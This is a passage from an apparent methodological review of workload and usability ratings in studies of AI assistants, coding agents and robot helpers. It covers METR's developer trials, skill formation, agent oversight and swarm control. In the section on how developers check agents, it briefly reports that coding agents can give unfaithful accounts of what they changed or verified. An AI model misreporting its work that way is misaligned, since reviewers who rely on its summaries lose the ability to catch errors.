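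Even if the result were significant, a floor effect would complicate it, because the professionals started so close to the lowest possible rating that the scale had little room to record an improvement. Their average rating for mental demand began at 2.33 on a scale that stops at 1, so it could fall by 1.33 at most, and the intermediates' average fell by more than that.

A floor effect can't explain why the professionals' average rose. But a rise of 0.50 among six people is only three scale points in total, which could be three people each moving up one step. It could be a real effect, since professionals who already know what to do must also read and judge the proposals, or it could be noise.

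The two groups gave similar ratings with the AI, so nearly all of the contrast comes from their ratings without it. Perhaps the professionals already knew which tools to use and the AI supplied that knowledge to the intermediates. Or the six intermediates may by chance have rated the version without AI unusually high, which would also make the drop in their ratings look large. The researchers describe balancing the order across all 12 people, but not within each skill group. Harder photographs would help to separate these explanations, because if professionals started at 4 or 5, their ratings would have room to fall.

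Creativity showed the opposite pattern. The professionals' total on the Creativity Support Index rose from 73.3 to 82.8 and the intermediates' from 74.2 to 77.8, but this difference was also far from significant (p = 0.336). A paper that reported only mental demand would suggest that the AI mainly helps less skilled people, while one that reported only creativity would suggest the opposite.

### Answers adapted to the reader's expertise

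Atelier proposed controls in the same way for everyone, whereas the assistant tested in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts its answers to the user's expertise. It answers questions about a business platform for managing customer data. Novices get plain language, examples and step-by-step directions, experts get short answers with more technical terms, and intermediates get something in between. The researchers inferred people's expertise from their job and their experience with the platform, and allowed it to vary by subject, because someone can know one part of the platform well and another hardly at all.

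Participants answered eight questions from certification exams in ten minutes with the standard assistant, and another eight with the adapted one. The researchers excluded three experts who finished without asking the assistant anything. That was reasonable, but it left only the experts who needed help. The analysis covers five novices, four intermediates and four experts.

The last two columns of this table show the changes for non-experts and experts. The experts' figures are calculated from the published averages for the whole sample and for the nine non-experts. Lower is better on every subscale.

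| Subscale | Standard, all 13 | Adapted, all 13 | Change, nine non-experts | Change, four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5.00 | 5.31 | +0.44 | 0 |
| Physical demand | 2.23 | 1.92 | −0.11 | −0.75 |
| Temporal demand | 4.85 | 4.69 | −0.22 | 0 |
| Performance | 4.38 | 4.08 | −0.67 | +0.50 |
| Effort | 4.53 | 4.38 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Frustration | 3.69 | 3.84 | +0.22 | 0 |

Mental demand and frustration rose slightly, while the other four ratings fell. The unweighted average of the six went from 4.11 to 4.04. Li and colleagues report no significance tests for these ratings, and the differences are tiny. Across 13 people, mental demand rose by four scale points in total and frustration by two.

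All of the increase in both came from the non-experts, whom the simpler answers were meant to help. Li and colleagues offer two plausible reasons. The answers for novices were longer because they contained examples and explanations, and the adapted assistant was slower because it made extra calls to the language model. Both are a nuisance with a ten-minute limit. The delay was not caused by the simpler explanations themselves, so a faster version might have got different ratings.

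The non-experts felt more successful with the adapted answers, although their average score on the questions where they used the assistant rose only from about 52% to 54%. Novices' scores rose from 49.2% to 56.0%, while intermediates' scores fell from 56.3% to 51.3%. Experts' scores rose from 68.3% to 74.2%, but they rated their own performance slightly worse. Each group had four or five people, so all of these differences could be due to chance.

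After the timed exam, the researchers showed four of the novices pairs of answers to some of their own questions, with no time limit. The novices found the adapted answer more helpful in 78.6% of comparisons and easier to understand in 85.7%. During the exam, participants overall had rated the adapted answers slightly harder to understand than the standard ones.

Time pressure probably explains the reversal, but in the follow-up people also saw the answers side by side instead of rating a whole session, and the researchers chose questions on which the assistant had been useful. The percentages are consistent with a total of 14 comparisons, several from each person, which is weaker evidence than one comparison from each of 14 people. Still, a TLX score from a timed exam is a poor guide to how novices would rate the assistant on an ordinary working day.

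The study also showed that how people write can be a misleading sign of their skill. In an earlier set of 1,198 queries, experts had used longer sentences and more jargon than intermediates. In the exam, however, novices wrote the longest queries and used the most jargon, because they tended to copy the wording of the questions. An assistant that judged expertise by these signs might have taken the novices for experts and given them the short, technical answers.

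### Clinicians and social media researchers

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* reports its results by clinicians' seniority. The copilot, AICare, estimates risks such as a dialysis patient's chance of dying within a year, and shows how the risk has changed and which test results contributed to it. Sixteen clinicians each assessed five patients with AICare and five from a plain summary of the records.

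| Group | TLX without AICare | With AICare | Change | p-value | SUS for AICare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine seniors | 44.39 | 38.35 | −6.04 | 0.306 | 67.22 |
| Seven juniors | 51.48 | 45.67 | −5.81 | 0.028 | 59.64 |

Average workload fell only 0.23 points more among seniors than among juniors, so the averages show almost no skill-by-interface interaction, although the paper describes the reduction as particularly pronounced among juniors. Only the juniors' reduction was significant at the 0.05 level, presumably because the seniors' individual changes varied more, but that difference in significance doesn't show that the groups responded differently.

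It's also unclear who counted as junior. The paper defines juniors as people with up to five years' experience, but its participant list includes only five such people. The published group sizes would match the list if the researchers also counted two nurses as juniors, each with 11 to 15 years' experience. If so, the junior group was partly defined by profession, and the comparison isn't purely one of skill.

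Senior clinicians gave AICare an SUS score 7.6 points higher than junior clinicians did. Scores differed more by workplace, with clinicians at a regional hospital giving it 72.2 and those in two departments of a national hospital giving it 56.0 and 55.0. Nobody rated the plain summaries on SUS, so these scores can't show whether AICare improved usability more for senior or junior clinicians.

The similar drops in workload may have had different causes for seniors and juniors. In screen recordings of nine seniors and three juniors, the seniors inspected points on the risk curve more often, averaging 2.13 against 0.60, and more often compared past trends with current results. The seniors took about 18 seconds longer per patient with AICare than without it, while the juniors took 36 seconds less. In the one department where the researchers could compare accuracy, it rose from 56% to 80% for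 five seniors and fell from 73% to 60% for three juniors. Neither change was significant, and the juniors' fall amounts to only two of their 15 judgements. But if the pattern held in a larger study, it would mean that TLX scores fell for seniors because checking became easier, and for juniors because they checked less.

*Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (Wang, Karwankar and colleagues, 2026) also reports on participants grouped by domain skill. Nine had used social media data in academic research and nine had not. All 18 tried AI4OSN, a website for collecting posts from X, labelling the relevant ones and summarising them with AI. Its average SUS score was 79.72, well above the usual 68, with novices averaging 81.39 and experienced researchers 78.06.

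Novices' scores in the AI4OSN study were 3.3 points higher than experienced users' scores, but the difference was not significant, and a rough 95% interval runs from 6 points lower to 13 points higher. This result doesn't contradict the geoscience study, in which experienced users gave higher scores, because those users had experience with the product itself, while "experienced" in the AI4OSN study refers to experience with the kind of research. Nearly everyone in both AI4OSN groups already used AI tools regularly, which may also have made their scores more alike.

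Participants gave the system high SUS scores even though the AI's labels often differed from theirs, and SUS has no question about accuracy. After labelling at least 25 posts as relevant or not, they saw the AI's labels and could change their own. On average, their final labels still differed from the AI's on 51.6% of posts, which is no better than chance. Disagreement ranged from 9.7% to 92.6% across participants, who chose their own topics and wrote their own instructions for the AI. Eleven of the 18 kept the default model, GPT-3.5, which was several generations old by 2026.

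The groups may also have treated the AI differently despite giving similar SUS scores. On average, novices changed 19.5% of their labels that conflicted with the AI's, while experienced researchers changed 12.8%. Novices also agreed more with the AI's summaries and sentiment analysis (4.19 out of 5, compared with 3.44), but this difference was not significant (p = 0.186). No expert checked the labels, so it is unknown which group was right more often.

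Wang and colleagues collected TLX ratings after each stage. On a scale from 1 to 7, mental demand averaged 3.83 for labelling posts and 2.00 for reading the AI's analysis. This difference doesn't show that the AI reduced workload, because reading a summary is a different task from judging 25 posts one by one, and nobody did either task with a comparison interface. The labelling stage also included checking the AI's labels. Since participants gave one rating for both, we can't tell whether checking was harder than labelling, which is what a designer of an oversight interface would most want to know.

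### The same mouse described as AI

People could tell which version had the AI in all of these comparisons except the one between two AI assistants. They may have rated the AI version higher because they expected it to be better. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) tested this in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* by giving 28 students the same computer mouse three times with different descriptions.

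The students completed three rounds of clicking on targets of different sizes at different distances, 675 clicks in all, and the order of the rounds varied. In one round, they used an ordinary mouse. In another, the researchers told them that machine learning would correct jerky movements and speed up long ones. In the remaining round, the researchers told them that an AI would also use their heart rate, oxygen level and sweat, and had them rest their left hand on a sensor that measured nothing. The researchers also staged a small connection error to make the AI more believable.

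| Description | Expected performance, 1 to 7 | Raw TLX | SUS | Wrong clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mouse | 3.61 | 39.23 | 83.21 | 9.00% |
| Predictive AI | 5.57 | 37.59 | 82.68 | 8.21% |
| AI with biosensor | 5.64 | 35.68 | 73.30 | 8.97% |

Both AI descriptions raised expectations by about two points (p < 0.001). They did not significantly affect workload (p = 0.46), the number of errors, or a combined measure of speed and accuracy. Nobody suspected the deception, even when the researchers asked about it at the end.

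The SUS result is less clear. The average was about 10 points lower with the biosensor, and a standard analysis of variance gave p = 0.02. The scores weren't normally distributed, so von Felten and colleagues relied on a test that uses only ranks, which gave p = 0.10. The students had to keep one hand on the sensor, and one student mentioned having to concentrate on it. If the drop is real, the students may have been accurately rating a more awkward setup rather than reacting to the word "AI".

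Many students described the mouse said to have "predictive AI" as smoother, faster or more intuitive, although it was the same mouse. The effect of the description appeared in their comments but not in their SUS and TLX scores. This is a reason to be careful with interview praise for AI tools, including the comments about Atelier.

The "predictive AI" description may still have affected the questionnaire ratings. By a rough calculation from the published test, it could have lowered the average workload rating by as much as 7 points or raised it by as much as 4. A 7-point reduction would equal the gap between the two versions of Atelier. Von Felten and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with sham AI, by Kosch et al. and Kloft et al., that also found no differences on these questionnaires. In games, however, players reported more immersion when they merely believed that an AI was adapting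 the game to them. Everyone in the new experiment knew how to use a mouse, and people may rely more on a description when they can't easily judge a tool themselves.

Expectations about AI could affect novices more than experts. The researchers suspect people who know less about AI are more easily swayed, but they had too few participants to compare subgroups, and nearly all studied technical subjects. They also didn't ask which mouse people preferred, so the experiment can't show how much of the preference for Atelier's AI version came from expectations. A third version of Atelier could test this by offering the same sliders as ordinary presets, with no mention of AI.

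## How developers judge their work with AI and how experience changes their oversight

The students who heard that their mouse contained AI expected it to help, but it made no measurable difference to their clicking. In a randomised trial of real AI tools by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers expected AI to save them time and still believed afterwards that it had, although it had slowed them down. NASA-TLX depends on a similar judgement, because people rate how successful they were on its performance subscale.

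### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

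| Source of the estimate | Effect of allowing AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

For a task that takes an hour without AI, the developers believed AI had cut the time to 48 minutes, when AI had raised it to about 71. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown could have been very small, but the 20% saving the developers believed in is well outside the interval.

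The developers recorded their own task times, so they knew roughly how long each task had taken. They misjudged how long it would have taken with AI instead of without it, or the reverse. They were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would be long. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew better, perhaps because the AI had less to add. This resembles a skill-by-interface interaction, with the same person's domain skill varying from task to task. But Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to draw firm conclusions about subsets of the data.

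### The measured effect with newer tools

The slowdown is a poor guide to current tools. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the returning developers' time by 18% (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers' time by 4% (15% less to 9% more). Neither saving is statistically significant. The change from 19% more time in the first experiment to 18% less for returning developers in the second is better evidence that something had improved. A rough calculation, which treats the two results as independent, suggests that chance alone would produce a change at least that large about 2% of the time.

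METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks the real saving is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part did not submit some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One developer did not finish any of the tasks where AI was not allowed. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others.

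An outside reanalysis of the same experiment suggests that developers can partly predict where AI will save them time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI saved 6% of the time overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. For the ten returning developers, a belief that AI saves 20% of the time would have been about right. That wouldn't mean they had become better judges, since the tools may simply have improved enough to match what they already believed.

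### How a mistaken belief lowers the workload score

Becker and colleagues did not use NASA-TLX, so the ratings in this table are invented. The ratings are for a developer who thinks AI made her faster, although it made her slower. The last column shows how she would have answered if she had known she was slower, assuming that she counts speed as part of success.

| Subscale, 0 to 100 | Without AI | With AI, as she rates it | With AI, if she knew |
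|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 65 | 60 | 60 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Temporal demand | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Performance (good to poor) | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Effort | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Frustration | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| Raw TLX | 38.3 | 35.0 | 40.0 |

Performance makes up a sixth of raw TLX, so a developer who overrates her performance by 30 points lowers her workload score by 5. That reverses the result, because the AI version appears to reduce her workload by 3.3 points when an informed rating would have shown an increase of 1.7. In the weighted version, the same mistake could lower the score by up to 10 points. SUS has a milder form of the problem because it includes a statement about feeling confident, and a developer who is wrongly sure of herself will score higher on it.

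The assumption about speed matters because the form doesn't define success. Becker and colleagues found that code quality was similar in both conditions, so a developer who cares only about quality could truthfully rate herself as successful, however long the task took. No other subscale would record the delay either. Temporal demand measures time pressure rather than time spent, so a relaxed 71 minutes can score lower on it than a hectic hour.

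That lower score might be accurate. Some developers in the trial said that working with AI took less effort, and Becker and colleagues list trading speed for ease as one possible explanation for the slowdown. A developer might reasonably prefer the easier 71 minutes, but her employer would be wrong to read the workload score as evidence that she got more done.

Expertise didn't keep these developers from misjudging the tool's effect on their speed, because they had expert knowledge of the code, not of that effect. To judge it, a developer would need to know how long the same task takes with and without the tool, and nobody does the same task twice. If a task takes a long time, she can easily conclude that it was hard. In the driving study discussed earlier, experienced drivers' performance ratings did seem to reflect how many simulated pedestrians they had hit, but a collision is much easier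 to notice than slower work.

A correlation with measured performance, which researchers sometimes cite in defence of performance ratings, doesn't make the ratings valid for comparing interfaces. Suppose every developer rates her performance accurately without AI but 30 points too favourably with it. Her ratings would still rank her AI-assisted tasks correctly and correlate perfectly with measured performance within that condition, but the comparison between conditions would be off by 5 points of raw TLX. The developers' time forecasts had much the same flaw. They ranked tasks fairly well but got the direction of AI's effect wrong. Having each person try both interfaces doesn't remove the error, because it occurs with only one of them.

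As a precaution, researchers can also report the average of the other five subscales. In the example, this average is 40 without AI and 38 with it, so a smaller advantage for AI remains, and it comes only from how demanding the work felt. Leaving out a subscale modifies the questionnaire, so this average should accompany the standard score rather than replace it. Researchers also need a separate measure of success, such as time, errors or the verdict of a reviewer who doesn't know which tool the developer used.

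### Learning a programming library with and without AI

Needing less effort is usually an advantage for people who already know their work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested people who were supposed to be learning. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before that helps a program handle several operations at once. Everyone had written instructions and web search, and a randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the complete answer. Participants had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

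The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The AI group was not significantly faster (p = 0.39), but all 26 of its members finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging. People without AI had more practice at it, because they ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Some of those errors came from misusing Trio, and fixing them required understanding how it works.

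These participants were new to Trio, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, nevertheless describes them as "mostly junior" in its summary. The people without AI had higher average scores at every level of experience, so general skill doesn't seem to have made up for having the assistant do the work. Only four participants had less than four years' experience, so the experiment provides little evidence about real beginners.

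Participants in the AI group rated the tasks as easier and also reported learning less. Unlike the developers in METR's trial, they were right about the direction of the effect. This may be because they answered these questions after taking the quiz, when they had just seen how much they didn't know. Some commented that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. If the researchers had asked before the quiz, the AI group might have reported feeling more successful.

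The effect also depended on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 members of the AI group into six patterns.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
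| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, and those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers to begin with, so the table can't prove that asking questions would have helped the others. It does show that people in the AI group did different work with the same interface.

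### What low effort means for a learner

Hart and Staveland define workload as the burden of reaching a particular level of performance, so a learner's workload depends on what counts as performance. The AI group produced working code with a lower workload, but many of them didn't come to understand Trio, so their lower workload doesn't show that AI made Trio easier to learn.

Learners face the same choice when they fill in the performance subscale. Someone who finished both tasks might mark 10, near the good end, if she is thinking of the code, but 60 if she is thinking of what she learned. That difference changes her raw TLX score by 8.3 points. A researcher can reduce this ambiguity by stating the goal on the form, for example "learn to use Trio well enough to work without help".

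Some of a learner's effort is wasted, however, and a good assistant should remove it. In Shen and Tamkin's last pilot study, several people without AI got stuck on basic Python syntax unrelated to Trio, and the AI group finished significantly faster. The syntax hints the researchers added for the main study saved effort without giving away anything about Trio, but an assistant that fixes a Trio error may remove the part of the task that teaches something. The effort subscale combines both kinds of effort in one rating, so a lower rating could mean that a trainee wasted less effort or that they missed some of the work they would have learned from.

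A test without the assistant would show which it was. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes the same distinction between how well people perform with AI and what they can later do alone. It reports that controlled experiments repeatedly find that performance with AI improves while later performance alone stays flat or declines, with large differences depending on how people interact with the AI. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz right after about half an hour of work, so they can't say how much either group would have remembered a month later. A professional who needs Trio only once may lose nothing by handing over the whole job, and for her the low effort rating would fairly count in the assistant's favour.

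### From approving each step to stepping in

The assistant in Shen and Tamkin's experiment answered questions in a chat window, whereas a coding agent can plan a job, edit files, run the code and fix its own errors before the user sees anything. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) had 20 students use both GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions, and an agent called OpenHands. All 20 used Copilot regularly, but none had used an agent before.

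The students solved 60% of the tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot (p = 0.02). They reported less cognitive load with the agent, averaging 3.95 on a five-point comparison where 3 meant no difference (p < 0.001). But 55% said they understood Copilot's output better (average 2.45, p = 0.07). This evidence isn't conclusive, and familiarity with Copilot may account for some of it. If the pattern is real, the agent made the work feel easier and left people less able to check it. Chen and colleagues used their own agreement questions rather than NASA-TLX, which has no question about understanding.

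The agent also changed how the students spent their time. Students who solved a task with Copilot took 25.1 minutes on average. Those who solved one with the agent took 27.9 minutes, including the agent's own work, but spent only 12.5 minutes reading its output and writing instructions. These averages cover only correct solutions, of which there were 5 with Copilot and 12 with the agent, judging by the percentages.

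People appear to supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a message and stopping.

| Behaviour | Newer users | Experienced users |
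|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user let the agent approve all its own actions | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns the user interrupted | About 5% | About 9% |

Newer users had fewer than 50 sessions in the first row and around ten in the second. The experienced users in the first row had about 750. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, users who stop approving each step are still overseeing the agent.

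The higher interruption rate is weaker evidence of vigilance than it looks, because longer turns give people more chances to interrupt. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, each message from the user set off about five actions in novice sessions and 12 in expert ones. "Expert" there refers to apparent skill at the task, which an AI model judged from the transcript, and not to the number of past sessions. Still, combining the two sets of figures shows what could happen:

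Newer users: 5 interruptions per 100 turns ÷ 5 actions per turn = 1 per 100 actions

Experienced users: 9 interruptions per 100 turns ÷ 12 actions per turn = 0.75 per 100 actions

Experienced users could therefore interrupt more turns but step in slightly less often relative to the amount of work the agent does. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from people who already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves, so not every interruption catches a mistake.

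The comparison has a survivorship problem like the one with the geoscience software. It includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so reaching 750 sessions by the following February took about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent from the start, and people who didn't trust it may have left. Anthropic doesn't show how much of the change came from individuals altering their habits.

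A product change has since made approval rates harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that several plans now start in a mode that lets the agent work for longer without stopping for permission. A newcomer who keeps the default settings will therefore look more like a veteran did in the earlier data. Anthropic justifies the change partly by noting that users approve 97% of permission requests, which suggests that manual review can become a habit. However, most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so careful reviewers would also approve nearly all of them, and the approval rate can't be used to distinguish them from people who click without reading.

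### How experienced developers check an agent's work

Interviews give a better idea of what the checking involves. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents for work at least once a week. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

Developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, worked out a plan with it and divided large jobs into small ones. They reviewed its output afterwards, but most of them rarely watched it work. This doesn't fit very well with Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users monitor their agents actively, although these developers mostly delegated small tasks that finished quickly. They tended to notice trouble from rough signs such as an unusually long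 run, which could explain some of the interruptions of slow or stuck agents.

Developers found the agents' code hard to review because there was so much of it and they hadn't written it themselves. One developer spent a long time trying to change a font size. After each correction, developers felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts that made the work manageable.

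| Shortcut | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Judge the work by the agent's plan | The agent may not have followed the plan |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests may not cover the fault |
| Skim the code, summaries and explanations | Subtle errors are easy to miss |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer can't recognise a mistake |

Another weakness of skimming a summary is that the summary may be wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that reviewing work afterwards depends on accurate information about what the agent changed, checked and delivered. It cites a study by Ferdowsi et al. in which a participant relied on a comment in AI-generated code that misdescribed what the code did.

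A developer's expertise can vary between programming languages. One developer released a feature written in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier. They read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted they were no judge of Go. Reading all that code must have taken some effort, yet it may have offered little protection. A high workload score therefore doesn't prove that oversight was effective.

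The developers' habits also depended on the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. All 17 were experienced users, so the study can't show whether novices take the same shortcuts, but it suggests that experts manage with less checking than an interface designer might assume.

### Equal workload scores for different work

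Suppose two developers use the same agent for similar jobs and have the same workload score. One is new to the agent and approves every action. The other has used it for a year, lets it run, and reviews the code at the end.

| Subscale, 0 to 100 | Approves each action | Lets it run, then reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 40 | 60 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 5 |
| Temporal demand | 50 | 30 |
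| Performance (good to poor) | 30 | 25 |
| Effort | 45 | 50 |
| Frustration | 35 | 40 |
| Raw TLX | 35 | 35 |

The newcomer makes many small decisions while the agent waits, whereas her colleague has long quiet spells and then has to make sense of a lot of unfamiliar code. Their subscale scores partly reflect this difference, but they could also have been identical. The newcomer might rate mental demand at 60 because she can't tell which commands are dangerous, and her colleague might rate it at 60 because he is tracing a fault through ten files. Either could also have a low workload score because they relied too much on the agent and accepted wrong output.

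Suppose the designers make the permission requests quicker to read. The newcomer's workload score falls to 28, while her colleague's stays at 35 because he never sees the requests. A researcher would find a skill-by-interface interaction and might conclude that experts are harder to help. But the colleague might have benefited just as much if he had been approving each action. To separate the effect of skill from that of supervision method, the researcher could randomly assign both novices and experts to each method, or at least record which method they used and how often they rejected an action or interrupted.

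It's also unclear what period the ratings should cover. The experienced developer may have spent days writing the standing instructions that now prevent the agent from making mistakes, and a form he fills in after today's session will leave that work out. He may also work on unrelated tasks while the agent runs, which made it difficult for some developers in METR's second experiment to report their time. His workload rating could likewise cover the 12 minutes he spent on the agent or the whole half-hour, including his other work. Asking for separate ratings of preparation, supervision and review would make it clearer which work he is rating.

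## Controlling a robot swarm directly or through a helper robot

*Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (Yadav, Jörg and Jain, 2026) compares two ways of controlling a simulated robot sheepdog. In a virtual-reality game, 24 people used the robot to herd a flock into a pen, steering it with a joystick in some rounds and giving it commands in others. Nobody steered the flock itself. People reported clearly less workload when they used commands, and they penned about twice as many animals. They could watch the robot work from start to finish, whereas a developer who hands a job to a coding agent may see little of the work until it is finished.

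### The two interfaces and the two flocks

The flock consisted of 25 simulated animals. Each kept a little distance from its neighbours, matched their direction, moved towards the middle of the group and fled the helper when it came close. Yadav and colleagues were interested in groups whose members nobody can program or command, such as birds near a runway.

With the joystick, people set the helper's direction and speed at every moment and had to work out a path round the flock themselves. With the commands, they pressed a button to make the helper flank left, flank right, drive or stop, and it carried on until they chose something else. For "drive", the program draws an outline round the flock, finds its centre C and measures the distance R from there to the farthest corner. It then sends the helper to:

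target = C − (R + d) × u

Here u is the direction from the flock to the pen, and d is a safety margin. The helper therefore goes to the side of the flock farthest from the pen and stays outside the flock to avoid scattering it. The program keeps recalculating the target as the animals move.

In a 2 × 2 repeated-measures design, each person used both interfaces with each of two flocks, one that stayed close together (high cohesion) and one that broke up easily (low cohesion). Each scored round lasted 90 seconds, and the order varied from person to person. After every round, people filled in the raw TLX on 21-point scales.

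| Measure | Joystick | Commands | F(1,23) | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean animals penned, out of 25 | 10 | 20 | 76.55 | 0.769 |
| Mean raw TLX, 21-point scale | 11.87 | 9.66 | 33.12 | 0.590 |

Both differences are significant (p < 0.001). Partial eta squared is F ÷ (F + 23) here, so for workload it is 33.12 ÷ 56.12 = 0.590. This means the interface explains 59% of the variation in workload that remains after the analysis removes stable differences between people and the effects of cohesion, not 59% of all the variation. The gap of 2.21 points is easier to interpret. It equals 11 points on the usual scale from 0 to 100, and the F value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 15.

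Yadav and colleagues don't publish the subscale averages. They suggest that the commands mainly reduced mental demand and effort, while temporal demand stayed similar because every round had the same time limit. That is plausible, but the performance subscale probably contributed too, since people watched their score on a live scoreboard. Performance alone would explain the whole gap only if its average rating improved by 6 × 2.21 ≈ 13 of the 20 available points, which seems unlikely.

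Several people probably preferred the interface they found more demanding. If the individual differences in workload were roughly normally distributed, about 21 of the 24 people rated the commands as less work, but only 14 preferred them. One person liked having "control over the agent at all times", while another chose the commands because they were "easier on the shepherd and harder on the sheepdog". When asked for an ideal design, 14 people suggested combining the two interfaces.

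Cohesion had a large effect on the scores (F = 85.13) but no significant effect on workload. A harder version of the typing test also got no higher ratings, but here the same people rated both levels of difficulty. Perhaps a loose flock lowered their scores without giving them more to do. Hart and Staveland also note that people can keep their workload down by lowering their standards or refusing to try harder. The paper doesn't report separate workload averages for the two flocks, so it isn't clear how close the ratings were.

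### Why NASA-TLX suits this comparison

The same people rated both interfaces on matched tasks, with the same pen, starting positions, number of animals and time limit. A difference in workload is therefore hard to attribute to anything except how people controlled the helper.

People could also see the helper circling the flock, and they did the same steering by hand in the other condition, so they knew what work the commands saved them. The scoreboard gave them a sound basis for rating their own performance, which the developers who misjudged AI's effect on their speed lacked. Workload fell while the score rose, so nobody has to decide how much performance is worth giving up for an easier task.

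However, the result comes from one well-designed helper. Its commands had a good herding strategy built in, and some of the drop in workload may have come from the game going well. If the helper had kept scattering the flock, using the commands could have been more work than using the joystick.

The research behind NASA-TLX already included supervising an automated system. Hart and Staveland observed that operators' jobs were moving from physical control to supervision, which made mental effort a larger part of workload. Yet POPCORN, their supervisory simulation, had the highest average ratings of the six groups of experiments. People had to select functions almost continuously, and delays brought penalties. Ratings of time pressure averaged 46, compared with 32 across all the experiments. Delegation saves little work if the person has to issue commands constantly, but each command to the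 sheepdog stayed in effect until the next one.

### Other robots and other forms of delegation

Three recent robot studies had mixed results. In *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026), ten people drilled with a robot that they either operated remotely or left to do part of the work itself. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 people collected rocks with a simulated lunar robotic arm, either by moving it with a joystick or by looking at a rock or target area and pressing a button to confirm. *HORUS* (2025) compares an interface for managing a team of mobile robots with one for driving them.

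| Task | Raw TLX, direct control | Raw TLX, delegation | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling | 61.7 | 32.9 | 0–100 |
| Collecting Moon rocks | 32.54 | 18.26 | 0–100 |
| Working with a team of robots | 2.48 | 2.43 | 1–5 |

Workload fell by nearly half in the first two tasks but hardly changed in the third. With the team interface, average mental demand was higher (3.1 against 2.5) and frustration was lower (1.6 against 2.5), so the two differences partly offset each other in the total. People who drove the robots tended to deal with one at a time, while those with the team interface sent them to different areas. Planning for several robots at once is extra work, and it may have used up the effort that people saved on steering.

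### Workload among novices and experts

Yadav and colleagues asked people about their experience with video games, robotics and managing groups of animals, but they don't report the answers or compare workload by experience. Their study therefore can't show whether commands help novices more than experts.

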